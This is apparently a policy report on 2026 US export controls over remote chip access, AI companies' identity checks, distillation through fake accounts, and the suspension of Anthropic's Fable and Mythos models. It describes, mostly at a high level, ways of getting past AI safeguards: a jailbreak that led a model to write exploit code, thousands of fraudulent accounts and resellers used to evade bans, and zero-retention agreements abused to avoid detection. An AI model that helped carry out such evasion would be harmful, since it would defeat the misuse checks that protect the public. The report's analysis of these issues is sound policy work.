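The table applies the rule to hypothetical rentals of H100 chips in Japan, which is not among the countries for which BIS has added a separate licence duty.

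| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Does the data centre need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 500 chips | 7.9 million | No |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 chips | 15.8 million | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents 500 chips at each of two linked data centres | 15.8 million | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents 500 chips from each of two unconnected providers | 7.9 million at each | Apparently not |
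| Three Chinese companies rent 300 chips each at one data centre | 14.2 million together | Unclear |
| A Singaporean company rents 1,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese company | 15.8 million | Yes |
| A Chinese retailer rents 1,000 chips solely to rank products | 15.8 million | No, if the exporter reports it |

Data centres are "linked" if they share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital connections. This matters most to large cloud companies, which routinely move work between sites. A company with eight linked data centres in eight countries would exceed the limit if restricted customers used 100 H100s in each. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest. Separation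 might also make the records easier to check, since an auditor could count the chips in one part of a building.

The linking test doesn't prevent a customer from dividing its order between unrelated providers. Each provider would see 7.9 million TPP and have no reason to apply for a licence. This is the structuring problem again, and the low limit makes splitting an order easier here than in frontier training. A company that wants 1,500 chips for inference can answer some requests from one data centre and some from another without losing speed, because the chips don't need to exchange data while they work.

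The three-company case is unclear because lawyers describe the count differently. WilmerHale write that BIS counts the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at a data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to the power provided to "a" restricted company. Under WilmerHale's reading, a data centre operator must keep a combined total for all its restricted customers, and a new tenant with ten chips could push that total over the limit. Under Katten's reading, the operator has to monitor only its large restricted customers.

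### Customers behind the customer

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a data centre needs a licence if a customer uses its chips to train or supply models that go to restricted companies, even if the customer is unrestricted.

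This closes an obvious loophole, in which a Chinese company hires a foreign developer to train a model for it. It also requires information that compute providers don't normally have. A provider can see that a Singaporean customer is running a large training job, but not the contract showing who ordered the model. If "supplying a model" includes answering requests through an API, the look-through would also affect operators of hosted models. A Japanese company that ran a chatbot on 1,000 rented H100s and sold access to a Chinese bank might then need its compute provider to obtain a licence. BIS is very unlikely to have meant that one Chinese subscriber should count as using all 1,000 chips, but an operator's lawyers would want BIS to confirm that in writing.

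The licence trigger depends mainly on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, whereas the checks that BIS expects cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in restricted countries. If a company has its head office in Singapore, no parent, and a 30% shareholder in Beijing, the checks should reveal the shareholder, but the shareholding alone would not make the company count as Chinese under the trigger. The supplier would have to decide whether it was a sign of a more serious problem.

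### What a supplier has to ask

The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable. The supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers are restricted companies. If the data centre refuses to answer or can't provide enough information, BIS now presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

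According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the supplier should obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including its findings on ownership. When the supplier ships chips without a licence, it must also tell the recipient that any later switch to restricted use will need BIS's authorisation. A data centre that later sells or moves the chips takes on similar duties, so the paperwork ought to go with them.

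Before November, a data centre could refuse to discuss its tenants and still receive chips. Under the presumption, a refusal now puts its supplier at legal risk, which gives the supplier a strong reason to send the chips elsewhere. The same applies if the data centre is unable to answer, which will be hard on data centres that sell mainly through resellers and may not know who the users are. But the presumption does not address plausible lies. If a shell company falsely tells the data centre that its owners are Thai, and the data centre passes this on in good faith, nobody has refused to answer. The supplier then has to rely on however well the data centre checked the shell company.

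The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre starts using chips it already has to serve restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a category that also covers events such as a sale within the same foreign country. Whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing the chips. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt, and foreign manufacturers can't avoid the requirement by building a small number of US chips into a larger machine.

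The rule seems not to cover data centres inside the US, because it controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s in Virginia would not trigger the new licence duty, though the same rental in Japan would. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

### Existing rentals and recommender systems

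A data centre that was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. That omission may not matter much to an operator that needs more chips next year, because BIS can make future supplies depend on compliance whether or not the current rental is illegal.

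The exception for commercial recommender systems covers software that ranks or suggests products and content, such as that used by online shops and social networks. BIS considers these systems less threatening to national security. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems that include generative models, which produce new text or images, do not qualify.

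A shopping site may well want to use the same chips to choose which shoes to show a customer and to write the shoes' descriptions, and the second use would end the exception. Compute providers normally can't read their customers' code, and the outward signs that separate training from inference are less help in telling a recommender from a chatbot, because both answer a stream of requests from the public. In practice, the exception will therefore often depend on what the customer tells the provider.

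### Five countries with a separate licence duty

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that chips may end up with prohibited users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Holland & Knight also report a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

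Recipients headquartered in the US, or whose ultimate parent is there, are exempt from the five-country duty if the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor ordering the same servers must wait for BIS to decide whether to grant one. The American company must still obey the limit on restricted customers once the servers are running.

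This duty makes up for a weakness in the customer checks. Before any tenant arrives, a licence for every shipment gives BIS a record of where the chips were supposed to go. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions or a worse status under US export rules on governments that tolerate evasion, which suggests it does not expect to supervise thousands of foreign server rooms alone.

### Does BIS have the authority?

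BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its rules already required a licence to supply chips to Chinese companies in third countries, and remote access gives those companies much of the same benefit. On this argument, BIS is still regulating chips, because it has always been able to restrict what foreign buyers do with certain American goods, including using them to serve a restricted company.

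WilmerHale answers that the rule also appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies without sending them anything. BIS's own guidance had excluded that service from its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control remote access through cloud services, which Congress described as an expansion of BIS's powers. If BIS needed the bill to control remote access, it is hard to see how it can do so without it.

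That is good evidence of doubt within the government, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an agency may ask for a law to remove a legal risk or to obtain wider powers. The House passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by 18 November. Unless the outgoing Congress enacts it, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

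BIS's position looks strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company, because the licence then concerns goods crossing a border for a known purpose. Its position is much weaker for chips that have been in Malaysia for two years. Those chips don't move when a new tenant logs in, so BIS has to call the change of tenant a transfer to regulate it. A court could accept the first use of the rule and reject the second.

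### Were some rentals already illegal?

BIS also claims that some chip rentals were unlawful before the new rule. According to National Law Review, BIS claims that renting to China has been a violation since October 2023, when it introduced the words "for an entity". WilmerHale describes a narrower claim, that a licence was already required if a restricted company bought the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power.

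If a Chinese company rented 1,000 of the 1,500 chips in a data centre, it had two-thirds of the capacity, and in BIS's view the supplier should have had a licence. The earlier requirement, as WilmerHale describe it, would not apply if the data centre had 10,000 chips, because the company would have only a tenth of the capacity. The new rule would cover both rentals. Nvidia's 51% condition kept Chinese customers just below half of an operator's business, but a large data centre could meet it comfortably and still be many times over the limit of 760 chips.

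BIS wants companies that broke the earlier requirement to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable", and a data centre operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 guidance has an obvious defence. BIS's claim is most persuasive when a data centre was filled with chips at a single Chinese customer's request, because those chips are naturally described as being "for" that customer. BIS would find it harder to persuade a court that a supplier should have worked out the 50% line for itself.

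### The first weeks

The politics behind the rule may affect how strictly the government applies it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS still has to process the licences, including those that operators need by February for existing rentals.

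Before publication, Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could help expose a false customer file, because a data centre that declares 500 chips should not draw enough power for 5,000. Holland & Knight expects the rule to immediately disrupt some chip designers in Israel and elsewhere, because it also tightens the checks that factories must make before they ship advanced chips.

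Companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advise them to focus on the size of the limit and how BIS adds up linked data centres.

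## How do AI companies check who is using their models?

The November rule controls chips and leaves the companies that run hosted models mostly free to decide how to check their users. Egan and Heim's scheme would have compute providers examine a few customers who each spend tens of millions of dollars, but no company can investigate hundreds of millions of users in depth. About 800 million people were using OpenAI's systems in April 2025, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

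The size of an order is also a weaker sign of risk when customers are using a model than when they are training one. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack may need only a few hundred messages. A customer who wants millions of answers can open thousands of small accounts under different names. Ansari lists the resulting "Sybil" queries, from the security term for one party posing as many, among the threats that come from users.

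Many customers also have customers of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people chatted on the apps with personas that Claude was writing. Checking these people's identities would not have helped, because they were the scheme's victims and had no accounts with Anthropic. Anthropic needed to know about the studio, which had reached Claude through resellers and many throwaway organisations.

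### The checks in use

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for documents only when a customer wants something sensitive or an account looks suspicious. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describe the basic checks, and OpenAI has a separate programme, Daybreak, for people who work in cybersecurity.

| Check | When it applies | What the customer supplies | What a pass allows |
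|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | The customer wants certain models, features or programmes | Business records, a physical photo ID, sometimes a selfie | Use of those models or features, if the customer meets any other conditions |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, for individuals | The person applies | A paid plan, a photo ID, a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on some general models |
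| OpenAI Daybreak Red | A business applies | Details of the business and its security work, with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on general ones |
| Anthropic identity and business verification | The customer wants certain capabilities, or Anthropic sees signs of abuse | A physical photo ID, sometimes a selfie; organisations add their legal name, address and registration number | Use of those capabilities, or keeping the account |

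OpenAI began checking organisations in April 2025. At first, a person could use an ID to verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese report on the spread of these checks. One willing person could therefore have verified about four organisations a year. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation and may block anyone who tries to verify more. This limit probably does more to prevent mass sign-ups than the ID requirement itself, because every additional account needs another real person.

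A business may also have to show that the person applying has authority to act for it, and OpenAI may compare the business's answers with official registration or tax records. If OpenAI refuses a customer, it gives no details and nobody can override the result manually, but the customer keeps its existing access. This is lenient towards honest customers who fail by mistake, but it also means that a dishonest customer is denied only the newer features.

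Ordinary ChatGPT users can face checks too. Wallstreetcn reports that since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated whether each user is a minor, based on the account's age, hours of activity, usage patterns and the user's stated age. Adults wrongly flagged as minors can lift the restrictions with a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the region.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity work

A request to find a flaw in software reads the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. Granting all such requests would help attackers, but a model would be useless to defenders if it refused them all. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 to use the customer's identity as additional evidence.

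Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, and only approved businesses can apply for it. Blue membership does not loosen the standard safeguards on OpenAI's most capable general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and Red customers that use it through the API must connect from listed internet addresses.

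OpenAI also requires individual members to sign in without a password and to own a physical security key, a small device that proves its presence to the website. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The ID establishes who opened the account, and the key is evidence that the same person is still using it. A stolen password alone is not enough to get in. The key cannot stop a member from lending it to somebody, or from attacking someone after passing the checks honestly.

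OpenAI does not allow Daybreak members to extend their access to their own customers. Members may not resell the access, build it into a product for outsiders or pass other people's requests through it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse.

Anthropic has similarly concluded that only users it has vetted should get the most advanced biological capabilities. It found two state-supported research projects in which scientists used Claude to design or redesign toxins. The stated aims were largely medical, but the same work could have produced either painkillers or incapacitating agents. Anthropic's classifier, software that screens requests for dangerous content, let almost all of it through because it is designed to catch help for novices with known biological weapons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably judge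 an expert's intent from the text.

The name of a user's institution doesn't establish the user's intent. A scan of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of which Anthropic judged to be ordinary civilian science.

### Ownership

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred Chinese-owned companies in other countries. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company may not use its services if businesses headquartered in unsupported regions own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. Anthropic reasons that such owners can face legal orders to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the subsidiary is.

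Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a Thai start-up. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the start-up, which is below the limit, but it can outvote all other shareholders at both levels. Anthropic also bars companies whose ownership structure subjects them to control from an unsupported region, and this rule would presumably exclude the start-up. A company with a single 30% shareholder in Beijing would probably be allowed.

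Anthropic has not explained how it finds this out. The business details it asks for identify a company but not its shareholders, and public registers vary in how much they reveal. The rule is much harder to apply to a shell company than to a well-known subsidiary. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, used a shell company to resell access to American models, and that the shell company had no obvious links to MiniMax.

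### Models sold through a cloud marketplace

A customer can also get Claude from Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Vertex AI. On Bedrock and Foundry, the cloud company manages the customer's account and sends the bill, so it usually knows more than Anthropic about who is paying. Anthropic can look for suspicious requests itself on Foundry, where it operates Claude, but on Bedrock it depends on AWS to notice them.

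OpenAI still decides which customers can use its riskiest products. A business that wants to use Daybreak through Bedrock arranges this with its AWS account team, but OpenAI must approve the business. The Blue and Red models have separate names on Bedrock, so it should be simple for AWS to give an account access to only one of them. AWS has the business's payment details and OpenAI has its application, so an investigator might need records from both companies.

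Copying campaigns have exploited this division. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of fake accounts that spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds, so each company sees only part of the pattern. Anthropic says that it now shares technical indicators of such activity with cloud providers and other AI developers, and that industry partners have seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. Egan and Heim suggested the same kind of sharing, but with cryptography, for split training runs.

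Knowing a customer's identity is also of limited use if the operator has not kept their requests. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the operator does not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic reports that state-linked users have abused such agreements to avoid detection. OpenAI does not include zero retention in Daybreak. Customers with zero retention who want to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must first set up a separate safety-processing arrangement.

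### Copying through false accounts

Most of the public evidence on how well these checks work comes from Anthropic's disclosures about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects when competitors covertly distil its models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer.

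Anthropic made a larger accusation on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted access to two of its models. Kundu (2026), in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, reports that Anthropic told two US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day.

Anthropic's September report gave new totals:

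| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
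| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The Alibaba figures overlap with those in the June letter, so adding them together would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic doesn't explain how the letter's 25,000 accounts relate to the two pools.

These figures all come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them without its logs. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, based on evidence that includes shared payment methods, synchronised timing and, in Moonshot's case, technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is specific enough to take seriously, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns in support of the chip export controls it favours. The totals are also a poor measure of how much a rival learned, because an "exchange" may be anything from a one-line answer to a long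 coding task. Fortune (2026) places the February claims in a longer argument over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. The checks target false names and stolen payment cards, which are fraud under any view of distillation.

A limit on requests per account would not be enough. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account, which a limit might catch. But Moonshot's ten-day operation relayed almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts and act against the organisation behind them. It can demand identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. It has also tightened verification for education, start-up and security-research accounts,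 which it says fraudsters exploited most.

### What an identity check misses

Resellers replace accounts faster than a company can ban them one by one. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing requests meant to copy its models with those of unrelated customers. Another reseller's account served more than a dozen customers within days, including one who used it to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Even if the reseller had registered that account with a real passport, an identity check would have identified only the reseller, not the virologist using the account.

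Stolen access is even harder to detect because the account belongs to a real customer. In one criminal case, attackers stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use a model, and used it for about three weeks. Checking the account holder's documents would have shown that the customer was honest, without revealing the theft.

Some copying requires no account. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic. Some people also use Claude without knowing it. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including those of a user it believes had links to the Chinese military. That user thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Most of the accounts that carried this traffic appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

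Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expects the grey market in access to American models to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban because it is so profitable. It considers direct action against particular companies more promising. Anthropic has suggested something similar, noting that Alibaba is listed on a New York stock exchange and has American investors. Such penalties would still require the account records to show which company was responsible.

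A stricter check at sign-up would make copying harder. If every account needed its own physical ID and live selfie, a campaign with 25,000 accounts would have to recruit or impersonate 25,000 people. Under the present rules, it has to do so only for the accounts that attract suspicion. But a company would have to ask every new user for these, because at sign-up it has little evidence of which ones are suspicious.

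### Privacy and exclusion

Face images are the most sensitive data in these checks because people can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password. Anthropic says Persona, an outside identity-checking company, collects and holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic sets the rules for keeping them and can view the records, for instance during an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. It also says it does not train models on them and will disclose them only under valid legal process.

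These promises cover how the companies intend to use the data, but they don't protect it from theft. Persona has also handled checks for OpenAI, so a single breach could expose customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The terms can also change. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* said that Persona would delete the data within limits set by Anthropic and by law. The August version omits that sentence and refers readers to the privacy policy for details.

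The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, reported claims by researchers that Persona compares users' selfies with a database of politicians and their relatives. The report is weak evidence about what happens to an ordinary ChatGPT user's selfie. Banks screen customers for political connections to detect bribery, and an identity company that serves banks would plausibly offer the same service. If an AI company used it, the company should explain why politicians' relatives need extra scrutiny when they use a chatbot.

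Identity checks also raise concerns about anonymity, because a verified account attaches a legal name to the questions people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and their employers. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more than monitoring a training run does. When a screenshot in June showed ChatGPT asking for an ID and a live face scan, Wallstreetcn found users comparing the process to opening a bank account and discussing a switch to models on their own computers. Customer checks would no longer cover anyone who switched, including any criminals.

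One reply is that most paying customers have already given their names to a card company, but a card company doesn't see their conversations, and free users have given no such details. A better reply is that the companies check only some people. This will become less convincing if the checks spread, and Anthropic has told users that the checks may spread as AI agents take on more complex tasks.

Some people cannot pass the checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse photocopies, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list. A refugee with a temporary paper permit, or someone whose passport is at an embassy for a visa, could fail without having done anything suspicious. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which helps some migrants. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers to look into failures. OpenAI says in its general page about identity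 requests, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, that it can make no exceptions.

Valid identity documents don't guarantee access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a customer says that Persona confirmed their documents in August 2025 and that OpenAI then denied them access without giving a reason. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had grounds that it didn't disclose. Because OpenAI's policy is not to give details about its decisions, the customer can't tell whether the denial was a mistake or a deliberate decision.

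A less intrusive method would let users prove they are eligible without revealing who they are. A government office or bank that already knows a person's identity would issue a signed digital credential to that person's phone. When an AI company asked whether the user was an adult living in a supported country, the phone would send a yes with cryptographic proof that a trusted issuer had confirmed it. The company would not learn the user's name or birth date. The phone could also produce a code that was always the same for that company and different for every other, so the company could limit each person to one account without identifying them.

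This would answer much of the objection about biometric data and some of the one about anonymity. It would do less for people without documents, who may have no bank or government office to vouch for them. Neither company's ordinary check could accept such a proof today, since both require a physical card. The method could keep children out and make it expensive to open 25,000 accounts, but it could not show who owns a company or stop someone from renting out a valid credential. After a serious crime, police would have a code instead of a name, unless the issuer kept a way to link the two. If it did, users would have to trust the issuer instead of the AI company.

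## What happened when the US government restricted access to a hosted model?

AI companies ask only some of their users for identity documents, mostly to catch fraud and misuse. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order. To comply without cutting off all users, Anthropic needed to know every user's nationality. It didn't have this information, so it switched off two models worldwide.

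### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

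Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the government.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. As quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", "wherever located". This covered foreigners living in the US, including some of Anthropic's own staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's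 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models that night and left its other models running.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos for organisations named in an annex, for those organisations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, and Fable returned on 1 July with an additional safeguard.

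Mythos came back more slowly. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the 26 June approval. When the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and foreign partners, so the government still had a say in who could use the model.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the result of the jailbreak as a working cyber weapon.

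Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the result had some outside support. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).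 When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belongs elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view correctly, the emergency is hard to explain, although CAISI may have reached that view only after the order.

The jailbreak may not have been the only concern. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the restrictions to fears that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, a concern that a better safeguard on Fable would not have addressed.

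### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS had already used such letters for chips, including one in April 2025 that required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, the only public record of that letter is Nvidia's financial filing.

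The June letter rested on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a BIS regulation that allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk for China, Russia and other countries of concern.

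Neither ground fits the order well. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis to the fear about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to foreign persons from any country, including Canada.

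On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the 2018 act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other developers would receive similar orders. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter doesn't require one. That may be true of such letters, but it doesn't explain how the department met the act's conditions.

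### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds depend on Anthropic exporting something when it answers a prompt. Under BIS's rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US counts as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". For example, a company would make a deemed export if it gave a visiting foreign engineer the secret design of a chip. The question is whether letting someone use Fable also "releases" Fable.

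*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that such access probably is not an export, because a user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The bureau's older guidance, which put cloud computing outside its rules, also supports this conclusion.

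According to the essay, Commerce will probably respond by pointing to distillation, since a rival that trains its own model on enough of Claude's answers does acquire some of the technology. In response, the essay compares a model to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. Engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to source code, yet BIS excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. This argument works well for someone who asks Fable a few hundred questions but is less convincing for a company that collects millions of answers, though an order against distillation could have targeted only those companies.

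Rozenshtein also considers the theory that a model's answers are the export. BIS's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop a controlled item, and some cyberattack software is controlled. A working exploit sent to a hacker abroad might meet that definition, but a summary of a lease would not. Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not single out any kind of answer.

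On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### Chips, weights and access

A chip seller has to check a limited number of buyers and shipments, and can do so before the goods leave, whereas a provider under access controls has to decide whether each new request is lawful. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly argues that rules written for separate transfers of an identifiable item now applied to a service anyone could call at any time.

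Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, although BIS was not enforcing it. Enforcing it would mainly have affected foreign employees who worked with the weights, and would not have kept foreigners from using Fable. Some of those employees might have been the people best able to repair the safeguards.

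### Sorting users by nationality

To keep Fable running for Americans while obeying the order, Anthropic would have needed to know:

- whether each user was a US citizen or permanent resident;
- whether each business customer was a US corporation, and which of its staff were foreign;
- who was behind the requests that arrived through resellers, apps and cloud marketplaces;
- whether the person at the keyboard was still the person whose documents it had checked;
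- who would receive the answer when a program sent the request.

The records that providers commonly hold answer different questions:

| Evidence | What it indicates | How it could mislead under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The approximate location of the connection | An Indian engineer in Texas looks permitted; an American on holiday in Rome looks foreign |
| Billing address | Where the payer is based | One company card can pay for staff of many nationalities |
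| Company registration | Whether the customer is a US corporation | It reveals nothing about the employees |
| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | A US subsidiary of a Chinese company is not a "foreign person", but a German working for an American-owned firm may be |
| Driving licence | The holder's name and age | US states also issue licences to foreign residents |
| Passport | Nationality | A permanent resident with a French passport is permitted |

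A passport is the best single item to ask for, but many Americans don't have one, and requiring it would wrongly exclude permanent residents unless Anthropic also asked about immigration status. Ownership was almost irrelevant to the government's restriction, though it matters a great deal for Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-controlled companies.

The order covered foreigners inside the US as well as those abroad, so Anthropic could not use location to tell permitted users from prohibited ones. An order limited to users outside the US would have been much easier to obey. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept Fable available in the US, although some users abroad would have evaded the block by routing their traffic through American machines.

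The deadline ruled out anything more careful. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. To check even 100 million of them in 90 minutes, it would have needed to complete about 18,500 checks per second:

100,000,000 ÷ (90 × 60) ≈ 18,500

With several months, Anthropic could have collected documents, but only by demanding proof of citizenship from everyone who wanted to use a chatbot.

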